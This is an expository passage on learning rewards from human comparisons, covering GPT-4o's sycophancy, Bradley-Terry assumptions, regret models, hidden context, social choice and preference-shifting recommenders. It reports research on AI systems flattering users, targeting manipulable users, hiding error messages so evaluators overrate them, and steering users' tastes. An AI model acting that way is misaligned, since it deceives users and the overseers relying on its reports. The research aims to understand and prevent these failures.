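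OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of what went wrong. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this reward, together with changes involving the assistant's memory of past conversations and newer data, had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much each contributed, though people often blame the ratings alone. An earlier OpenAI note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

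OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The results of automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

That response was weak evidence, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also added to the training signal. If users reward agreement, a sycophantic model will do well in both training and trials. As with the robot hand, people approved of what they could see, and a user who has just received a warm reply can't yet see whether the advice was good. Neither fresh ratings from the same users nor a more accurate model of those ratings would have helped. The people who noticed something before the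 release were testers whose job was to compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles.

An average rating can also hide harm to a minority of users. In experiments with simulated users, Williams and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained on user feedback can learn to target the users most susceptible to manipulation. If such a model behaves well with everyone else, its average rating still looks high, and a random sample of conversations may include none of the manipulative ones.

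After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

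## What the pipeline assumes about a person making a comparison

To turn people's judgements into a reward, a program needs a theory of how people judge. In the usual theory, a person's choice depends on the difference between two options' scores, with some random error, and a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. The theory also assumes that the person can see what matters and had a preference before being asked. The people who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o were probably sincere, but a reward model could have predicted their ratings perfectly without making the advice any better.

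### Choices follow a noisy score difference

The Bradley–Terry model makes strong predictions about comparisons nobody has made yet. If people pick answer A over B three times out of four, and B over C three times out of four, the model gives the answers strengths of 9, 3 and 1. It then predicts that people will pick A over C nine times out of ten. Preferences based on a single score are always transitive, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they can't prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves the converse, that a reward model can represent any transitive set of preferences.

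The assumption is most plausible when one quality dominates the judgement, such as how far a simulated robot has moved to the right, but answers from a language model differ in several ways at once. Suppose a labeller picks the more accurate of two answers, or the shorter one if their accuracy scores differ by 5 points or less. Answer A scores 90 for accuracy and is long, B scores 85 and is of medium length, and C scores 80 and is short. She prefers B to A and C to B, because each pair differs by only 5 points, but she prefers A to C, because they differ by 10. Her rule is sensible, but it produces a cycle of preferences that a single score per answer cannot reproduce.

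The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules like this in 1969, and researchers still disagree about whether individuals really have such preferences. Many cycles come from combining the answers of several people, each of whom is consistent. Recent measurements mostly concern language models used as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when the models compared long answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a rate of 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model. These figures matter to developers who use AI judges, but they are not evidence about people.

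A cycle in single answers also doesn't refute the Bradley–Terry model. If a judge follows the model exactly and compares each pair of three equally good texts once, her choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time. A cycle in her majority choices, after she has answered the same questions many times, would be better evidence against the model. Even then, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that an AI judge with cyclic choices may be switching between several rankings, each of them consistent.

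The formula also requires that a person's choice between two options doesn't depend on how they are displayed or which other options are available. Search clicks violate both conditions, as the experiments with swapped and reversed results showed. The version for four texts has a similar weakness. If a labeller likes texts A and B equally, she picks each half the time. If we add a near-copy of B, the formula predicts that she will pick each text a third of the time, but she may well still pick A half the time and split the rest between B and its near-copy.

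Lindner and El-Assady argue that models of this kind are too simple, because feedback depends on who gives it and in what setting, and changes as the person and the system adapt to each other. A doctor, for example, may check a system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. They say that researchers use simple models mainly to keep learning tractable, and that more realistic ones would probably make it harder. *B-Pref* moved toward more realistic models with simulated judges who make mistakes, skip some pairs or give more weight to the end of a clip. But Lindner and El-Assady point out that those simulations were not based on human data or research on cognitive biases.

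Nor can the model tell a bias that most judges share, such as trust bias in search clicks, from a real preference.

### Learning without a single score

DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every labeller picks y₁ over y₂, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that result only with an infinite difference in reward, so DPO keeps pushing the probabilities of the two answers apart and the KL penalty loses its effect.

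Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the difference a fixed target instead. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the loss as

loss = (β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) − ½)²

where y₁ is the preferred answer. When labellers disagree, some judgements pull the difference towards ½ and others towards −½. For a single pair, it settles at the share of judgements in favour of y₁, minus one half:

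| Judgements in favour of y₁ | Difference in implicit reward, DPO | Difference, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

With β at 0.1, IPO lets the odds of the preferred answer over the other grow up to about 148-fold. The evidence that this limit helps comes from small illustrative problems. IPO still gives each answer one implicit reward, so it can't represent a cycle of preferences. It trains the policy to beat the answers of one fixed opponent.

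*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) goes further and replaces the reward model with a preference model. This model takes two answers together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first, so it can represent cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one way to build such a model, which gives each pair of answers a score that changes sign when their order is swapped.

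If preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer, so training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a term from game theory. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describes it in this setting as a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Suppose A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A policy that always gives the same answer loses to some other policy two-thirds of the time, while one that gives each answer a third of the time wins half of its comparisons on average against any policy.

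Now suppose that A beats C and C beats B slightly more often, 67.2% of the time, and that B beats A slightly less often, 65.7% of the time. A reward model scores A highest by a tiny margin, so a policy that simply maximises the reward will always answer A. The equilibrium hardly moves, giving A and B 34.3% each and C 31.3%. Munos and colleagues use an example like this to argue that their method respects varied preferences better. The contrast would be smaller in practice, because a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model when the rewards are nearly equal.

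They also show that maximising a score and winning comparisons can be different goals even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose the table-wiping arm can use a steady method that always earns 1, or a risky one that earns 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky method earns 2 on average but loses about 58% of its comparisons with the steady one. Which method is better depends on whether one excellent result makes up for four poor ones, and the win rate does not measure the size of a success.

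During training, the policy writes one answer, an opponent writes another, and the predicted preference serves as the reward. The choice of opponent made a large difference in a test on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version trained against a blend of the current policy and the starting model, and beat ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. A version that trained only against the starting model beat RLHF 14.8% of the time. The team says the experiment does not show that Nash learning is better, since the two approaches relied on different learned models and nobody tuned them carefully. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) has since applied the idea to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

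### People judge a clip by its total reward

The usual theory also needs a way to score a clip of several steps, and most research since 2017 has used the sum of the rewards in the clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where the clip starts and ends. In their example, an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. One two-step clip shows the agent moving towards the goal, and another shows it moving away. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either.

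Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

where V* is the return that the best policy would get from that point on. If the goal is five steps away at the start of both clips, V*(start) is −5:

| Clip | Sum of rewards | Steps left at the end | V*(end) | Regret |
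|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | 3 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | 7 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

With the difference in regret in the logistic function, a person picks the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

Summed reward can also favour the wrong clip. Knox and colleagues describe one car that escapes a crash with a scrape, and another that is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. Only the first car loses points, so the second has the higher total, although most people would surely prefer the first.

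Contrastive preference learning also assumes that people judge behaviour by its regret, which it defines as the negative of the summed optimal advantages. The 2017 Enduro experiment fits this view too, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking.

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The player gains 50 points for reaching the destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a point or two for each step, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these values as amounts of money, played the game, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the team removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained.

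| Model of human choice | Average loss on unseen comparisons |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, but neither model predicted them well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds roughly to giving each actual answer a 57% chance, and summed reward's loss of 0.62 to a 54% chance. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, which is more direct evidence that they consider more than the sum.

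The regret model's practical advantage was greatest when data was scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, it led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model usually stayed slightly ahead. The team had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which had otherwise performed worse than random behaviour.

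Learning from regret also requires demanding assumptions. A person has to recognise good behaviour, which is harder in a field she doesn't know. She also has to judge decisions by their quality rather than their luck, so she has to count buying a lottery ticket as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked. A program that learns from regret has to estimate how well the best policy would do under each reward it considers, which takes much more computation than adding up rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler and so much research builds on it.

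If people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward, the program learns something closer to an advantage and uses it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake, which resembles the confusion over what TAMER's scores meant. The undetermined constant also becomes a problem again when an algorithm adds up advantages as if they were rewards.

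The two models agree when actions have predictable results and both clips begin in the same state and run to the end of the task. Short clips of robots usually start in different places and stop midway, so summed reward is a weak assumption for them. It is a safe assumption for single answers from a language model, because both answers respond to the same request and each is complete. The 2025 paper also notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either assumption. The models disagree again in longer conversations, where a good reply may only put the user in a better position for the next step.

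In recommendation, the assumption seldom arises in this form, because clicks and survey answers each concern one item at a time. PrefRec did compare whole histories, but it made the comparisons with a script designed to add up levels.

### The person sees what matters

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object fooled people because the camera showed the scene from one side. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical theory of this kind of failure. It assumes that a person sees only part of what happened, forms beliefs about the rest, and compares behaviours by the return she expects given those beliefs. An ordinary reward model doesn't account for these beliefs, so with enough comparisons it learns how good a behaviour looks to her, and the policy then maximises that.

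In the theory, such a policy can go wrong in two ways. In deceptive inflation, it makes people overestimate its results more than the best policy would, which makes it look better. In overjustification, it corrects people's underestimates but does the task less well. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends her one hour a week with an adviser proving how much work she has done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that a policy that is best by appearances but not in fact must show at least one of the two faults relative to a policy that is best in fact but not by appearances. The proof requires that the same events always look the same to the person.

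One of their examples shows both. An agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and we can suppose that hiding a failure loses one more point. The person sees only the log. If CUDA doesn't appear there, either the agent stopped or it hid a failure, and she has to guess which.

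In the table, the trusting judge puts the probability that such a log hides a failure at 50%, and the suspicious judge puts it at 90%.

| What the agent does next | True value if CUDA installs 50% of the time | Value to a trusting judge | True value if CUDA installs 10% of the time | Value to a suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
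| Tries, with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the agent should try to install CUDA and show any errors. But a visible failure is worth −4 in total, while the trusting judge thinks a log that doesn't mention CUDA is equally likely to be worth 1 or −5, which averages −2. Training on her comparisons therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation.

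More suspicion solves that problem, and with these numbers a judge whose suspicion is above 83% removes the agent's incentive to hide errors. But it creates another problem, called overjustification, in the second situation, where CUDA will probably fail and the agent should stop. The judge takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent learns to attempt the installation anyway and leave the errors visible, because an honest failure looks better to her than an honest decision to stop.

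The theory does not require any intention to deceive. The same problem would occur with DPO, because it comes from the comparisons. It would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, since she could then estimate its average result without looking at the log. But real judges know the policy only from the behavior they have seen, and the policy keeps changing.

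The natural remedy is to include the judge's limited view in the reward model. In four small tests with simulated judges, this led to the best policy three times, while the ordinary method never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. In that test and the failed one, the comparisons could not show which policy was best, even in principle, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The method also requires knowing what the judge believes about things she can't see, which varies from person to person. The other remedies Lang and colleagues mention are having people check some cases in full, at greater cost, or letting them question the system about what it did.

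The assumption of full visibility is most plausible for Atari games, where nearly everything relevant is on the screen, and for a summary if the labeller has read the original text. It is weaker for a robot seen through only one camera, and for a person who clicks on a search result before she has seen the page. Recommender users also can't react to items the system never shows them. The hardest case is language models that search the web or run commands on a user's behalf, since the user doesn't see much of that work. Even when everything is visible, a labeller may not have time to check it. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues in which language models learned deceptive behaviour from feedback of this kind.

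### The preference exists before the question and fits into a number

Lambert and colleagues distinguish between assumptions, which theorists state openly, and presumptions, which practitioners build into their methods without stating them.

| Assumptions | Presumptions |
|---|---|
| People have preferences and goals | A finite amount of data is enough to find the best behaviour in a complex setting |
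| Every preference can be measured as a number | Rewards still work when preferences shift with time and context |
| A higher reward means better behaviour | Pairwise choices are an adequate basis for human values |
| A best solution exists | One model can combine many people's preferences |
| | A reward model contains only the preferences in its training data |
| | Training draws on all these preferences equally |

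The distinction is useful because people can check a stated assumption. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a number can represent someone's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity. Labelling projects rely on this conclusion but rarely check the conditions. Some evidence already counts against individual entries in the table. Over-optimisation shows that behaviour can get worse as the learned reward rises. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, a reward model's starting point mattered a great deal, which suggests that the model also carries over something from its earlier training.

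The most basic assumption is that the person has a preference to measure. Lambert and colleagues cite economists who think preferences are too hard to measure because people also have preferences about their own preferences. Others treat "preference" as a convenient label for a mixture of habits, social norms and duties. Lambert's later textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side. Both are competent, and it's hard to say which is better, whereas a factual question, such as who is president of the United States, has an answer anyone can look up. A labeller who has to choose between the poems probably had no opinion about such poems before being asked.

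This may do no harm if labellers without a preference pick at random, because their answers split evenly and the reward model gives both poems the same score. But people with no firm opinion are also easy to influence. If most of them pick the longer poem, or the one on the left, the reward model learns a preference that the question created. Lambert and colleagues note that how options are displayed can change what people prefer, and ask whether judging many examples in a row does so too. Developers can deal with position by varying the order of the options, but length is part of the answer, so labellers' tendency to favour long answers ends up in the reward.

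### Is the main risk the move from control to language?

Lambert and colleagues see the main risk in moving from control, where a task usually has a definite best solution, to language, where goals are vaguer.

Many household robot tasks also have vague goals. The hidden side of the simulated grasp and the evidence against the summed-reward assumption both come from control problems, so neither weakness is unique to language models.

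Recommender systems had the problem of vague goals before chatbots did, as when YouTube had to choose between clicks and watch time. Someone has to decide whether a single number will describe a user's impulsive preferences or her reflective ones.

Some language tasks, such as mathematical problems, have a right answer that a program can check, often more reliably than a robot's reward can measure whether a table is clean. Others, such as writing a poem, have no right answer. The distinction that Lambert and colleagues draw between fields therefore seems to apply within each field. One assumption became safer in the move to language, since it is reasonable to compare complete answers by their total reward.

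A single reward model now has to cover a wider range of things. Christiano and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each robot task, with a short list of priorities. A chatbot's reward model has to handle medical questions, jokes and computer code, and Lambert and colleagues ask whether it should treat health care in the same way as choices about food. The Bradley–Terry model sets the reward gap between two answers by how consistently people choose one over the other, not by how important the difference is. Suppose 99% of labellers prefer a neatly formatted answer to a messy one, but only 60% prefer an answer with the correct dose of a drug to one with the wrong dose, because most of them can't tell which dose is right. The reward gap is 4.6 for the formatting and 0.4 for the dose. If the reward model adds the two effects together, a neat answer with the wrong dose will score higher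 than a messy answer with the right one.

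## What the pipeline assumes about many people and about time

The usual reward model treats disagreement among labellers as noise around one shared score. It makes no distinction between a disagreement about the dose of a drug, where some labellers are wrong, and one about how blunt an assistant should be, where they may want different things. It also assumes that what people want stays the same while the system acts on them.

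### A majority that loses

Suppose a writer asks a language model for feedback on a short story, and labellers compare three replies. Reply A is blunt, B is tactful and C is vague. Sixty percent of labellers rank them A, B, C. The other 40% dislike bluntness and rank them B, C, A. A majority therefore prefers A to each of the other replies. But a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of every pair scores A at 1.24, B at 1.55 and C at 0, so it ranks B first.

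| Comparison | Share of labellers | Prediction of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

One score per reply can't reproduce all three percentages, so the fitted scores only approximate them. Each answer moves a reply's score up or down by the gap between the actual result and the predicted one, and these changes cancel only when the reply's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Both columns add up to 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the reply with the most wins must have the highest score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof along these lines and traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournaments.

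Ranking by total wins is called the Borda count, after an 18th-century French proposal for elections in which a candidate gets a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents the same case with five people and three colours, and calls the result counterintuitive. The result is easier to defend than that suggests, because B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40%. As Halpern and colleagues note, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and critics object that these can be bland.

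The result's dependence on the other replies is harder to defend. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. With C and three rewordings of A that everyone likes equally well, each version of A has 0.6 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.7 wins and B has 4 × 0.4 + 1 = 2.6, so A is first again. Language models produce many rewordings of the same answer, so the ranking can depend on how often each answer turned up in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in large groups of similar ones, but it requires a definition of "similar".

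People can also gain by lying under the Borda count. If the 60% claim to prefer C to B, B's wins drop to 0.8 and their favourite comes first.

Optimisation then magnifies small gaps in reward. B leads A by 0.31 points. If the starting model gives both replies equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 gives B 1.4 times as often as A. With β = 0.1, it gives B about 21 times as often.

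### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects which answer people choose but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions she received. If the reward model is trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their Borda count across all the hidden contexts.

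Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else, because it annoys them. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the assistant should mention it. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average value if hidden context makes people's values vary in the same way for every answer.

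They propose predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the network gives answer a an average μ_a and a standard deviation σ_a, and

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ marks an answer that people value very differently. The team tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, some of which workers had judged for helpfulness and some for harm. When they trained on helpfulness alone, the text explained 89% of the variation in reward, and for harm alone it explained 77%. For the combined data it explained 53%, so the method had detected the mixture without knowing which instructions applied to which comparison.

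The distribution can also make a system more cautious. The team tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and measured how often they scored that reply above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so 25% of the time. Another version of the distributional model did so 32% of the time when it ranked replies by their average, but only 13% when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of their distributions. Its accuracy on helpfulness was two points below the ordinary model's. The team tested only ready-made replies and did not train a chatbot on the new rewards. The method also wouldn't solve the problem with the Pell Grant information, because the comparisons still don't show how badly a few students need it.

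### One user, each user or everyone

A robot that serves one person mostly avoids the problem of combining different people's preferences. The exoskeleton program that Bıyık describes looked for a gait that suited its wearer. A recommender keeps a separate list of numbers for each customer, so it can score the same horror film differently for someone who loves the genre and someone who hates it. But it still combines preferences when engineers set one weight for likes and one for watch time for all users, as they usually do.

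Language models usually learn from labels pooled across many people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that RLHF was originally meant for a single person's feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that if the labellers are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the policy follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple argument for personal reward models. If one user wants formal answers and another wants casual ones, a shared model scores both styles about equally and satisfies neither user. But each user supplies only a few comparisons, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a separate model for each would overfit. It instead trains a shared starting model that can be fitted to a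 new user with a few updates.

Other methods represent each user with a list of numbers, as a recommender does. They learn a few scores that all users share, such as one for formality and one for brevity, and how much weight each user gives to each score. Only the weights have to be learned from that user's own comparisons.

A developer could also show the reward model a user's past comparisons with each new request. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found that models used this way fail to pick up the preferences those comparisons express. Their method instead uses the comparisons to update parameters specific to the user.

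Reward models still predict individual users' preferences with only modest accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs an answer that follows a particular user's criteria with one that violates them, and the best existing reward model chose correctly 75.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Reward models for groups need less data from each person. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that they matched the preferences of each group of workers better than a shared model did, but it measured only agreement with known preferences, not the quality of text from a policy trained with these reward models.

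Halpern and some of his colleagues also developed a method that needs no predefined groups. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed percentages. In the story example, a model with a weight of 60% that ranks A, B, C and one with a weight of 40% that ranks B, C, A reproduce all three percentages exactly. The assistant could then offer both replies or ask the writer which style she prefers.

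### Flattery and division

The main objection to personal rewards is that many people like to hear that they are right. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models generally agreed with users more when given a stored profile of them. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, and added context about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic.

Personalisation can make a model more emotionally validating without making it defer more to the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on moral dilemmas and requests for personal advice. In the dilemmas, seven of the nine gave significantly more emotional validation when personalised, but whom they blamed did not change consistently. In the advice task, six gave more validation, yet personalised answers were less likely overall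 to accept the user's view of the problem.

Both experiments concern information that a model has about its user, not a reward model trained on that user's approval. Training on one user's approval could make flattery worse. OpenAI thinks users' ratings had this effect in the GPT-4o update, even though those ratings were pooled across users.

Halpern and colleagues also report that some researchers want limits on personalisation because they worry it narrows what people see and reinforces their existing views. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences is a small example, since it became less partisan mostly by removing posts from the other side. A reward pooled across users, unlike a personalised one, has to be acceptable to people who disagree.

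### Choosing the voting rule

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. For the three replies to the writer, the rules differ as follows:

| Rule | Result | Who gets their last choice |
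|---|---|---|
| Most total wins (the usual reward model) | B | Nobody |
| Most majority victories | A | 40% of people |
| Nash equilibrium, without a KL penalty | A | 40% of people |
| In proportion to first choices | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 40% of people, 60% of the time |

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend current practice in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, arguing that it is often closer to majority rule than the Borda result suggests. If developers reduce each pair's labels to a majority verdict before training, the reward model ranks answers by how many majority victories they have. Xiao and colleagues add that most pairs get only one label, which has the same mathematical form as a majority verdict. But one person's label may differ from the verdict of the population's majority. If a random labeller judges each pair of story replies once, B wins both its comparisons 40% of the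 time and A wins both 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle.

Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium that social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. In the story example, majorities don't form a cycle, so the equilibrium always gives A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a policy that reflects the sizes of groups in the population, an approach similar to the one in the last row.

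Another way to judge a rule is by how far people's average reward can fall short of the best possible average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proved that the Nash method has the best worst-case guarantee that comparisons allow, and that RLHF's guarantee can be much worse. It left open what happens when the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* found that RLHF is nearly as good on average as the best possible model in that case, and that the loss is moderate unless the two distributions are extremely different. This is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers, but a minority can still get a bad result when the average is high.

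All these results assume that the reward model can score each answer independently. A real network uses the same parameters for every answer, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that basic guarantees can then fail. Even when every labeller prefers one answer to another, a fitted linear reward model can rank them the other way round, because the parameters that best fit the remaining comparisons get that pair wrong.

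Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions, and *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this result to RLHF. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that elections and RLHF differ in ways that affect what such theorems imply. For example, an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can always write another answer.

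Asking people better questions may help more than finding better rules for combining their answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong, opposing preferences. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

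*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to aggregating preferences at all. Labellers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not what would make their own lives better. If most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, counting their votes ignores the writers, who might deserve a veto. If most labellers don't notice a form of discrimination, giving them equal votes will train the model to overlook it too. The paper recommends training assistants to meet standards for a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. This fits what labelling instructions already do, but people who disagree about how blunt an assistant should be may also disagree about what makes a good one.

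### A recommender that moves its users

A person's preferences can also change over time, and a system can cause the change. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, either because more content suits them or because people who hold them respond more predictably. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement can therefore increase it by moving users towards those tastes.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates a recommender that can shift its users' tastes. Each user's taste and each item's content are directions on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two match. At each of ten steps, the recommender chooses one of six mixes of content and the user picks an item. Her taste then shifts towards whatever she expects to find engaging in future, though she also gives weight to her current taste.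 All users' tastes start near 130 degrees. The team made users' choices more predictable near 80 degrees, and especially near 270, so that a recommender could get more engagement there.

Researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to plan ahead. They then rated the items each user chose by three standards: the user's taste at the time, her taste at the start, and the taste she would have developed if shown random content.

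| Taste used to rate the items | Immediate | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items users chose had no value to them when judged by their original tastes. Planning ahead also drove users into one small region of the circle. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

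In the last column, the reward also includes the other two ratings, which penalises changes that the earlier or undisturbed user would not welcome. Engagement is 30% lower than in the unpenalised version. The team calls this loss slight, but a company might not accept it.

A real company can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The network ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm. The planning recommender's rating by users' starting tastes was −0.08, but the network estimated it at 1.28. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The simulation shows how the incentive works but doesn't measure how strong it is on any real platform.

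### Which version of the person counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should maximise if its actions can change the reward function itself. In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, exposing him totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that plans three steps ahead will convert him. They compare eight possible goals:

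| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | Changing people can pay |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep a believer in his beliefs |
| Bob at the end | Converts him even if it plans only one step | Ignores who he was before |
| Bob now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Can favour clickbait |
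| Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving that course |
| Bob at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Rules out useful influence, such as teaching |
| A version of Bob that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Designers have to justify it |
| Every possible Bob, none worse off than without the system | Leaves him alone | May permit no action at all |

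Recommenders trained on engagement resemble the first row, since each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. Ordinary RLHF for language models is closer to the third row, because labellers judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Relying on a person's starting preferences does not always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though each step is then worth −10 points by his new standards.

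### Evidence from real users

Recommendations affect what people choose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, cites research on Google News, YouTube, Spotify and other services in which personalised recommendations increased consumption more than non-personalised ones. This doesn't mean that recommendations change what people want, since someone may watch more because she finds films that suit her existing tastes.

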